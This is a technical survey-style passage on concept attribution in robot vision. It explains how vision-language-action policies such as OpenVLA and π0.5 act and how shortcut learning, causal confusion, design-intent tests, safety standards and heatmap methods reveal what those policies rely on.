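# Concept Attribution in Robot Vision: Testing Whether a Robot Acts on the Visual and Spatial Concepts Its Engineers Intended

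## How a robot turns images into actions, and what it means to rely on a concept

Concept attribution in robot vision is the study of which properties of a scene a robot's actions depend on, considering only properties that a person can name, such as the colour of a block, the distance to a cup, or the state of a traffic light. The question arises because many robots now run on neural networks that learned their behaviour from recorded examples, not from rules such as "find the cup, then move the gripper to it". To build a robot that picks up cups, engineers collected examples of people doing the task, trained a network to reproduce them, and checked that the robot succeeded. A robot can pass this check without depending on the cup. If the cup stood in the same place in every example, a network that steers the arm to that place does as well as one that steers it to the cup, as long as nobody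 moves the cup.

A robot's *policy* is the trained function that turns its observations and any instruction into its next actions. A *concept* here is any property of the scene or the robot's own state that a person can name.

It is fairly easy to tell what information an older, modular robot acts on. Its perception program takes the camera image and outputs a list of objects and their positions, such as "one cup, 40 cm ahead, 10 cm to the left". A planner uses the list to compute a path, and a controller drives the motors along it. Engineers can read the list, and the planner has no other information about the cup, so the arm can only act on what the list contains. The perception program may still rely on something unintended, for example if it is a neural network that recognises cups by the saucers under them, but engineers can test that program separately.

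An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns pixels into motor commands. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write that these networks lead on self-driving benchmarks but lack the clear interfaces that once let engineers test each module. Household robots have also moved to end-to-end policies. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that outputs target positions for a robot's arms and grippers 50 times a second. Simple controllers track those targets, with no separate path planning or collision detection. No stage between the camera and the motors outputs the position of an object such as a cup.

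### One camera frame, step by step

π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Such a policy starts from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text, and takes images and a written instruction to robot actions. The simplest one to follow is OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters that *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced.

Suppose the camera delivers an image of a table with a cup on it, and the instruction is "pick up the cup". OpenVLA uses only this image and no earlier ones, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. A vision encoder divides the 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each patch. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the words of the instruction become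 vectors too. Patches and words are now both *tokens*, meaning positions in a sequence, each with its own vector.

The sequence then passes through the language model, a stack of 32 *layers*. Each layer takes the vector at every token, combines it with information from the tokens before it, and outputs a new vector. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its *activation*. In OpenVLA each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, so the image patches alone produce over 33 million numbers per frame across the stack. If the network represents the cup's position anywhere, it does so in numbers like these. But according to Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, no single coordinate has a meaning that a person could name, because the network packs more quantities into a layer than the layer has coordinates. (Sparse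 autoencoders, which a later section explains, are an attempt to unpack them.)

The final output is seven numbers that specify the gripper's movement along three axes, its rotation about three axes, and whether it opens or closes. A language model outputs words, so OpenVLA's developers turned these numbers into words. They split the usual range of each number, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins, and reassigned the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to stand for the bins. If the usual movements along one axis run from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide. The model outputs seven of these action tokens, the arm moves, and the camera delivers the next frame. This cycle repeats about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

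### Learning from demonstrations

OpenVLA acquired this behaviour by *imitation learning*. People operate robots through a task while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Black and colleagues give the objective that VLAs typically share:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

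Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the demonstrator's next stretch of movement. Training scores a policy only on the probability it gives the recorded movements, regardless of what the policy depends on. The policy can therefore learn to rely on a *shortcut*, an unintended concept that predicts the right movement in the training data, such as the spot where the cup usually stands.

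VLAs rarely start from random weights. Most are made by *fine-tuning* an existing network, which means continuing to train it on new and usually narrower data. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a vision-language model on 970,000 robot demonstrations, going through the data 27 times, and a laboratory with its own robot will often fine-tune the result again on its own tasks. The starting network can already distinguish cups from bowls because it was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. But fine-tuning only trains it to produce the right movements, and it may learn to do so without using that distinction.

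### Action experts and trajectory scorers

Many newer VLAs do not write their actions as words. They add an *action expert*, a separate and usually smaller part that generates the motor commands. π0.5, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, is the one that recurs most in the research on concepts. Its input includes several camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Given a broad command such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask in plain text, for instance "pick up the plate". The action expert then produces a whole chunk of upcoming actions at once, by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

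$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. In use it starts from pure noise ($\tau = 0$) and follows its own predicted directions for ten steps until a clean chunk remains.

For some purposes, the subtask text serves as the lost interface, since an engineer can read in it that the robot is about to go for the plate and not the cup. But the images still feed directly into the computation of the movement, and the text does not specify where the arm will go or which pixels will influence the movement.

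GR00T, NVIDIA's family of models for humanoid robots, has a similar division. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first version, in which a vision-language model condenses each frame into 64 tokens and an action module uses them to generate 16 actions at a time. *GR00T N1.5* (2025) reports a test that shows why success alone is a poor guide to what a robot relies on. Two fruits lay on a table, and the instruction named the one to put on a plate. Both versions consistently put a fruit on the plate, but N1 chose the named fruit 46.6% of the time and N1.5 chose it 93.3% of the time. With two fruits to choose from, N1's rate is roughly what one would expect if the name had no influence. For N1.5, NVIDIA froze the vision-language model during training so that robot data could not alter it, but it also changed the loss and the data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

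A newer model, π0.7, followed in April 2026, with a language model of four billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models as a hosted service, which it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Researchers who want to record or alter activations generally need a copy of the network on their own machines, which is probably why so much of the evidence concerns OpenVLA, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. Researchers would need to test whether that evidence carries over to newer models.

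Self-driving cars often use another kind of end-to-end policy that scores candidate trajectories. It takes camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command such as "left". Some planners use a fixed list of possible paths, while others generate or refine the candidates for each scene. The network estimates how well each path would do on avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground, obeying traffic lights and making progress, and the planner picks the path with the best overall score. The named sub-scores make the choice easier to interpret, but they don't show which visual cues the network used. For example, a poor traffic-light score could come from the red lamp or from the stationary cars in front of it.

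### The concepts that matter to a robot

Image classifiers mostly involve visual concepts, such as colour, shape, texture and object type. A robot also needs spatial concepts, such as how far away a cup is, whether it is left of a plate, and whether the gripper is close enough to grasp it. Other concepts, such as joint angles or a car's speed, come from sensors other than the camera. These matter for attribution because a policy can rely on them instead of the image. For example, a driving policy can predict a car's speed a moment later fairly well from its current speed, without using the view of the road.

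Ahmed and colleagues separate *state concepts*, such as "the bowl is grasped", from *decision concepts*, which describe what the robot will do next, such as "the gripper closes next". When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too soon. If the internal signal for "gripper closes next" is on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is still off, their method attributes the failure to an early decision to close rather than an error in position. A policy has to compute its next action, so finding a signal for the decision to close is expected. Finding a signal for the distance to the bowl is more informative, because a policy could in principle work without one.

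### Rollouts and the LIBERO tasks

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated, and a success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. Rollouts are *closed loop*, meaning the policy's actions change what the camera records next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image may not match any demonstration, the next action may be a little worse, and the errors can build up. An *open-loop* test runs the policy on recorded data and compares its output with a reference, so its errors don't affect later frames. Driving research relies on open-loop benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which are inexpensive and safe but can miss failures that develop only when the policy is in control.

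Most manipulation studies use closed-loop rollouts in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. A rollout succeeds when conditions such as In(A, B), meaning object A is inside object B, are met, regardless of how the arm got there.

The benchmark's four suites differ in ways that matter for attribution. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two identical bowls in different places, so the robot cannot tell from appearance which one to take. In the Object suite, each task has its own object to pick up. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the goal varies. The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands, and researchers often use the ten long ones as a separate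 suite. Fine-tuned VLAs now succeed in over 90% of LIBERO rollouts (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*), but a score like that does not show what the policies depend on.

### Present, encoded, used

In the earlier example of a robot told to pick up the cup, asking whether it relies on the cup combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the cup is *present* in the scene. A person or a simulator can check this without examining the network's internals.

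Another question is whether the cup is *encoded*, meaning that someone can read its presence or position from the policy's activations. A common way to check is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on activations from frames with and without a cup, and then test it on new frames. A cup can be present but not encoded, for example because it is too far away to fill even one patch. The network also sometimes encodes a cup where there is only a bowl.

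The last question is whether the concept is *used*, meaning that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the action. If someone slides the cup 10 cm to the right without changing anything else on the table, and the arm still goes to the old spot, then the cup's position did not determine where the arm went, even if a probe can read that position accurately from the activations.

Distinguishing the three matters because each failure needs a different repair. If the cup is outside the camera's view, the robot needs another camera. If the cup is in view but isn't encoded in the activations, that suggests a problem with the vision encoder. If the network encodes the cup well but the arm goes elsewhere, a better encoder will probably not help, and the demonstrations are a more likely source of the problem.

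A model can encode information without relying on it to act. Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs with different kinds of prompt, including correct, empty and negated instructions. A linear probe on the late layers of each model could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the models did encode the instruction. They then ran OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of action tokens, with no instruction at all. In the Object suite, its success rate was 96%, compared with 100% with the correct instruction, a difference of two rollouts out of 50. In the Goal suite, removing the instruction reduced its success rate from 98% to 12%.

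The suites' designs suggest why. In the Goal suite, the image is the same for every task, so only the instruction can determine what to do, whereas in the Object suite the scene seems to be enough. The same kind of policy can therefore encode its instruction throughout but depend on it heavily in one set of scenes and hardly at all in another. This means a claim that a policy "uses" a concept is incomplete unless it specifies the scenes in which it holds.

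## Stating design intent so that it can be tested

A success rate does not show whether the cup's position determines where the robot's hand goes. Engineers who intend that it does therefore need to predict what the hand will do when the cup is outside its usual surroundings.

A small calculation shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose that in every demonstration a bowl stands exactly 20 cm to the right of the cup. Call the cup's position along the table $c$ and the bowl's position $b$, both in centimetres, and suppose the policy moves the hand to

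$$h = w\,c + (1-w)(b-20).$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. With $w=1$ the hand goes to the cup, and with $w=0$ it goes to the spot 20 cm left of the bowl, whether or not a cup is there. In training, $b-20$ always equals $c$, so $h=c$ for every $w$, and all of these policies fit the demonstrations perfectly. They also succeed in any new rollout where the bowl is still 20 cm to the right of the cup, even if both are somewhere new on the table.

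If the bowl is moved 10 cm to the right and the cup stays where it is, the hand goes to $c + 10(1-w)$ and misses the cup by $10(1-w)$ cm. For a policy with $w=0.3$, the miss is 7 cm. The size of the miss measures how much the policy relies on the bowl, which can't be determined from any number of successes in the original layout.

The table below shows how far the hand's target moves, in centimetres, when someone shifts one or both objects 10 cm to the right. The policy in the last row has memorised a single spot, so it fits the demonstrations only if the cup never moved in them.

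| Policy | Cup and bowl both move | Only the cup moves | Only the bowl moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cup ($w=1$) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixes the two ($w=0.3$) | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Goes beside the bowl ($w=0$) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Goes to a memorised spot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is better to record where the hand goes than whether the grasp succeeds. If the gripper opens wide enough to tolerate an error of 2 cm, a policy with $w=0.9$ misses by 1 cm and still picks up the cup, so it would succeed as often as a policy that ignores the bowl.

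*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) uses a cup and a bowl to make the same argument for any linear policy with any number of inputs. In the example above, each demonstration gives the policy the inputs $(c,\; c+20,\; 1)$, where the 1 allows for a constant offset. The intended weights are $(1, 0, 0)$. Adding any multiple of $(-1, 1, -20)$ to them leaves the policy's output on every demonstration unchanged, because $-c + (c+20) - 20 = 0$. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore fit the demonstrations equally well, and more demonstrations with the same layout cannot narrow them down. Once the bowl moves independently of the cup, the added term no longer cancels and the policies give different outputs. Dai and colleagues also saw this problem in a coffee-making task, where a robot trained with existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail once the bowl was gone.

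In real demonstrations, the bowl would never stand at exactly 20 cm from the cup, but a little variation may not help much. If the distance typically varies by half a centimetre, the policy with $w=0.3$ has a typical training error of 0.35 cm, which could easily be smaller than the variation in how people place the gripper. The data then favour the cup over the bowl only slightly.

### The invariance condition and two tests

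Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe an observation as a combination of a core feature $u$, which determines the right action, and a shortcut feature $v$, which only accompanies $u$ in the training data. A policy ignores the shortcut if its actions $a$ satisfy

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u).$$

In the example, this means once we know where the cup is, learning where the bowl is does not change the probabilities of the robot's movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same definition, but its $v$ covers every factor that should not affect the action, such as the background and the camera's viewpoint.

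A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible but does not explain why a network would learn it instead of the intended concept. Tong and colleagues add a second factor, availability, which is how easily the network can extract a feature. For example, a large red bowl is more available than a small white cup on a white table because it fills more image patches. They argue that in a linear policy, gradient descent starts with the inputs that covary most strongly with the action, whether or not those inputs cause it. So if both cues predict the movement, the more conspicuous one may get most of the weight.

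Tong and colleagues measure a policy's dependence on the shortcut by the conditional mutual information $I(a;v\mid u)$, the information that $v$ adds about the action when $u$ is already known. In the cup-and-bowl data, the bowl's position follows exactly from the cup's, so this quantity is zero for every $w$. Even a policy that goes straight to the spot beside the bowl would get a perfect score. The measure is therefore useful only on data in which $u$ and $v$ vary independently.

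A robot that never moves also satisfies the condition, since its actions depend on neither object. Engineers therefore need two tests:

- Change $u$ while holding $v$ fixed. The action should change in a way stated beforehand.
- Change $v$ while holding $u$ fixed. The action should not change.

The words "in a way stated beforehand" matter because an unfamiliar scene can disrupt a policy for many reasons. If the hand wanders at random after someone moves the bowl, the policy is fragile, but the bowl's position may have little to do with where the hand goes. If the hand lands 7 cm to the right after a 10 cm shift and 3.5 cm after a 5 cm shift, the bowl's position is by far the most likely explanation.

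A testable version of the intention might read as follows. When one upright cup is in full view and the gripper is empty, moving the cup by up to 15 cm moves the grasp point the same distance in the same direction, to within 1 cm. Moving the bowl by up to 15 cm, without blocking the arm, moves the grasp point by less than 1 cm. The numbers are illustrative, but a claim in this form specifies the scenes in which it should hold, and a test can show it to be false. Policies such as π0.5 start each movement from random noise, so two runs in an identical scene differ slightly. The tester has to average over repeated runs, or reuse the same noise, before attributing a difference to the bowl's position.

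### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The bowl is a shortcut because of how people laid the table, but a policy can also acquire shortcuts from the consequences of the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images of the road and the dashboard, and an identical network trains on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

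Testing the network on recordings held out of training, the usual check in machine learning, would not reveal this error because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too. The correlation breaks only when the network takes control, because its own actions then determine whether the light comes on. Giving a policy more information can therefore improve its score on held-out data while worsening its behaviour.

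de Haan and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by adding the previous action to what a policy sees. In the video game Pong, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. The policy with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the policy without it, and played worse. They also pointed to earlier results by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past path had a lower error measure on held-out data than one without it (0.83 against 0.99). But it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The spread across runs was large, especially for collisions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

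De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as the remedy. They write the relevant question as $p(A \mid do(X))$, where $do(X)$ means that someone sets the observation $X$ directly instead of waiting for it to take that value. If an experimenter switches the brake light on by hand while the road is clear, an expert driver keeps driving, which shows that the light does not cause the expert to brake.

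If an observation has $n$ separate factors, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten factors. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any chosen subset of the factors. They then found the best subset either by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards.

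Later work narrowed the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that repeat the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of causal confusion in policies that see several past frames. People collecting demonstrations can usually choose the starting state, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses that freedom to find and mask confusing observations. It tests this on two simple simulated control tasks. OpenVLA has less opportunity to copy its last action because it sees only the current image, but this does not prevent causal confusion involving the bowl.

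This research defines the right answer as whatever caused the expert's action. Dai and colleagues likewise assume that people act only on the features relevant to the task. But what engineers intend can differ from what the expert does. For example, a demonstrator might use the bowl as a landmark to find the cup more quickly. A policy that also uses the bowl would then imitate the demonstrator correctly but not do what the engineers want. Demonstrations alone cannot establish what the engineers intended, so someone has to write it down.

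### Intentions that are hard to write down

Many concepts matter only during part of a task. The cup's position should guide the hand until the gripper closes, and the coffee machine's position should guide it afterward. If a test moves the coffee machine before the gripper closes and finds no effect, that result is consistent with the design. Engineers can account for this by stating the phase in which each claim applies, for example in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "until".

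*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts this notation to camera images. One example requirement is that a gripper must not drop an object it is holding until the object reaches a deposit box. Engineers define each concept with reference images, such as pictures of an object the robot has not yet grasped. A pretrained vision network turns these pictures and the current camera image into vectors, and the concept counts as present if the current vector is within a threshold distance of at least one reference vector. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances over four consecutive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The requirement "always not grasped" therefore fails at the fourth frame, where the gripper has in fact grasped the object.

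Their monitor checks what is happening in the scene, not whether the policy's action depended on it. A policy that used the bowl to find the cup would therefore satisfy every requirement as long as the bowl stayed in place. For attribution, the notation is more useful for stating when each of the two tests applies.

Another difficulty is that the robot should sometimes use context. If someone puts the bowl between the hand and the cup, the arm ought to go around it. If the bowl hides most of the cup, its usual position beside the cup is reasonable evidence of where to reach. Under a strict reading of $P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$, both would count as shortcuts. The version of the claim given earlier avoids this by applying only to the grasp point, and only when the cup is in full view and the bowl does not block the arm. Similarly, in driving, a queue of stationary cars is a good reason to stop,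 but the car at the front should stop because the light is red. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the intended behaviour, which cannot be determined from the image alone. Dai and colleagues warn that training methods that vary colours or remove backgrounds can confuse a robot whose user wants it to respond to a particular colour or background cue.

The hardest cases involve concepts that nobody thought to list. Xing and colleagues define $v$ to include everything irrelevant to the task, which is too much for anyone to vary in full. One of their policies had learned to choose its task from the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction, and engineers who checked only bowls and lighting would have missed this. People also cannot express every concept they use. Dai and colleagues mention visual cues that demonstrators use without being aware of them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical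 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that safety requirements for systems with learned components are rarely available as complete formal specifications and are scattered across regulations, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated expectations. It proposes that large pretrained models draft candidate requirements, which consistency checks, experiments and human reviewers would then validate.

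Moving only the intended object can reveal shortcuts that the engineers didn't list. In the linear example, the weights on all the cues that moved with the cup in training must add up to 1. If the hand follows the cup for the full 10 cm when only the cup moves, the other cues have a combined weight of zero, even if no one has identified them. If it follows for only 3 cm, other cues account for the remaining 7 cm, and the engineers know to look for them. However, the test cannot separate the cup from its shadow, because the two move together. It would also miss hidden cues whose weights cancel out. And a cue that never varied in training, such as the lighting, can have any weight without affecting the fit or this test, so the engineers can detect its influence only by varying it.

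### Specifications over named concepts

So far the claims have concerned physical changes to a scene. Another approach is to state the intention as a logical formula about concepts and have a computer check it against the network's activations. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, developed a specification language for this purpose. A typical formula is

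$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which means that whenever the network labels an image a truck, the concept "wheels" should be more strongly present than the concept "ears".

Evaluating "wheels > ears" requires defining the strength of a concept. Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. They averaged the vectors of several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels". They then fitted a linear map, with an offset, from the activations of the network under test to CLIP's space, and measured each concept's strength by comparing the mapped activation with the concept's direction. This uses CLIP to check for concepts, so no one has to label each image for wheels and ears.

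Mangal and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. Using 18 concepts, they wrote 522 comparisons that ought to hold, 72 of them for trucks. A solver then searched whole regions of activation space for counterexamples, such as a point that the network would label a truck although "ears" scored higher than "wheels". If the solver found none, the comparison held throughout the region. The comparisons held only in small regions, and the regions where none failed each contained just one valid input. A region drawn around the activations of real images also includes points that no real image would produce, and Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to these points.

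Even a successful proof would not show engineers that the model predicts a class for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues describe such formulas as checks of this. The formula concerns which concepts are encoded when the network outputs "truck", and a network could encode wheels strongly and still base its answer on the road beneath them. The proof also depends on how well CLIP represents each concept and on the fitted map, which accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images.

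In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same comparisons for the more modest purpose of detecting and locating classification errors. They recorded which of 324 comparisons hold for correctly and incorrectly classified images, and flagged a new image if its pattern looked more like the incorrect ones. This detected errors with about 80% accuracy. For about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, the fault appeared to lie in the encoder, which computes the representation. For the other 60% or so, the representation seemed adequate, and the fault lay in the final layer, which picks a label. These two kinds of error resemble failing to encode a cup and encoding it but not using it.

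Both studies tested image classifiers, not robots. Stating a robot's design intent requires claims about distances and positions as well as object parts, and a robot outputs movements instead of class names. A formula such as "if the gripper closes, then the cup is between the fingers" is easy to write, but showing that a caption-based checker can judge it accurately would take separate evidence.

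### What road-vehicle safety standards require

Carmakers already have to argue that their perception systems are safe, which raises the question of whether they must show what those systems rely on. The most specific document on machine learning is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies that create hazards even though nothing has broken. A network that relies on a shortcut falls under ISO 21448, because it computes what it learned to compute. The ISO catalogue lists the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

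The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that the range of applications and the pace of change make it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended sources for a system's safety requirements, including its functional requirements, a definition of the inputs it should handle, safety analyses, and insufficiencies discovered in operation. An engineer could write "braking at a red light must depend on the lamp" as a safety requirement, but the list does not call for it.

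Much of the framework concerns measured performance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target metrics and error rates for the AI component. Error rates have the same weakness as success rates. If the test data preserve the correlation between the cup and the bowl, every value of $w$ meets the target.

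The standards are more relevant where they deal with causes. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of explanation each clause requires in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and a set of academic guidelines. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which leads to an error that can spread through the system. Its clauses on safety analysis require developers to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies, and ISO 21448 also requires them to identify triggering conditions. Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work at NVIDIA, conclude that a ranking of influential inputs cannot meet these requirements, because it does not show what leads to what. Their conclusion depends on reading "cause" as something an intervention would establish, and they acknowledge that other readings would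 allow more methods.

None of this requires concept-level evidence. The scope, introduction and clause headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention it, and neither do Priyadershi and colleagues' criteria for identifying hazards, monitoring a running system and investigating incidents. An annex lists explainability among the safety-related properties, but ISO labels that annex informative, meaning that it is guidance rather than a requirement.

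Concept tests could still supply evidence for the chain of causes. In the cup-and-bowl case, the triggering condition is a bowl out of its usual place, the insufficiency is a weight of 0.7 on the bowl, and the error is a 7 cm miss. A driving study suggests that changing a condition directly and measuring the effect may be the most dependable way to find such links. Priyadershi and colleagues tested a driving VLA on 1,996 recorded clips, adding seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, darkness and blur, to the images. A causal model fitted to the results linked four of the seven to changes in the planned path at the standard statistical threshold, and only three at a stricter one. Simply comparing the clips with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven.

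## Heatmaps and attention maps: where the policy looks

A heatmap requires only the network and one camera image, whereas measuring how far a hand follows a bowl requires a robot or a simulator with editable scenes. The heatmap colours each region of the image by how much that region contributed to the output, under some definition of "contributed". If it highlights the bowl but not the cup, an engineer has reason to suspect a shortcut before moving anything.

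*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the maps made for reinforcement learning agents into three kinds, based on whether they are made by perturbing the image, computing gradients, or reading out attention weights. Researchers also apply all three methods to VLAs.

### Computing a heatmap for an action

The simplest method is to cover part of the image and see how much the output changes. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Covering OpenVLA's 256 image patches one at a time would take 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

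Gradients are much cheaper. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$, and the heatmap displays

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A large $S_i$ means a slight change in the brightness of pixel $i$ would change $y$ a lot. The output $y$ has to be a single number. A classifier outputs one for each class, but a robot policy outputs many numbers for each movement, and the engineer has to choose one, such as the gripper's sideways movement at the next step. A map for sideways movement can differ a lot from a map for closing the gripper, and the map for π0.5 can also vary with the random noise from which the policy generates the movement.

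Pixel gradients tend to look speckled. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, get smoother maps by working at a late convolutional layer. Such a layer outputs a stack of small images called channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $y$ over each channel $A^k$ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

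Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a channel. The maximum keeps only the regions that push $y$ up. This makes sense for a class such as "truck", but if $y$ is how far the car steers to the right, the map leaves out whatever pushed the steering to the left, and the engineer needs a second map for $-y$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output value and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to it (the input's value times its weight), the basic rule gives input $i$

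$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1. Its inputs get relevance 6 and 2, which still total 8. Because every step preserves the total, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output, ignoring constant terms in the network. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 would get shares of 240 and −232. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and they can give different maps of the same decision.

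### Attention weights

Transformers such as OpenVLA already compute something that looks like a heatmap. At each layer, every token gathers information from other tokens by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from them,

$$o=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1. An attention map displays these weights from the action tokens to the image patches.

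Each layer has several sets of weights, called heads, which researchers have to combine. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) takes the 18 layers of a VLA's action expert and averages each layer's weights over all heads and three steps of the action-generating process. It adds the identity matrix, which represents the information each token carries forward from itself, and rescales every row to sum to 1. It then multiplies the 18 matrices together, a technique called attention rollout, to produce a 16-by-16 map, and uses the map to choose which part of the image to crop.

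An attention weight doesn't measure how much a patch affects the robot's movement. Patch $j$ adds its weight times its value vector, $\alpha_j v_j$, and later layers may discard it. If a wall patch has weight 0.9 but its vector has a component of only 0.1 in the direction that matters for the movement, it adds 0.09 in that direction. A cup patch with weight 0.1 and a component of 5 adds 0.5, over five times as much, though it looks almost dark on the map. In later layers, the token at a wall patch may also carry information about the cup that it gathered earlier.

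One partial remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, so that large weights with little influence count for less. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about images, and argues that the resulting maps are more selective and faithful than plain rollout.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compared an attention map for π0.5 with a score based on interventions, using a task of closing a jar. The attention spread widely over irrelevant background, while the interventional score highlighted the gripper fingers and the jar lid. The study still concludes that π0.5 retains some dependence on the background. Scattered attention alone cannot establish that, because the policy could attend to the background without its movement changing. Likewise, the share of attention that VLAs give to the words of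 an instruction does not establish how much those words affect their actions. A later section compares that share with what the robots do.

### A bright region is not a concept

Suppose a heatmap for a grasp highlights an orange box. The policy may depend on the box's color, its being the brightest thing on the table, its rectangular outline, or its position. These are all properties of the same pixels, so policies that depend on different ones could produce the same map. They would fail in different situations, though. A policy that depends on color might miss a blue box, and one that depends on brightness might go wrong when someone puts a white plate on the table.

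For position, the chain rule makes the gap explicit. If $c$ is the cup's position and $h$ is the hand's target, then

$$\frac{dh}{dc}=\sum_i\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial c}.$$

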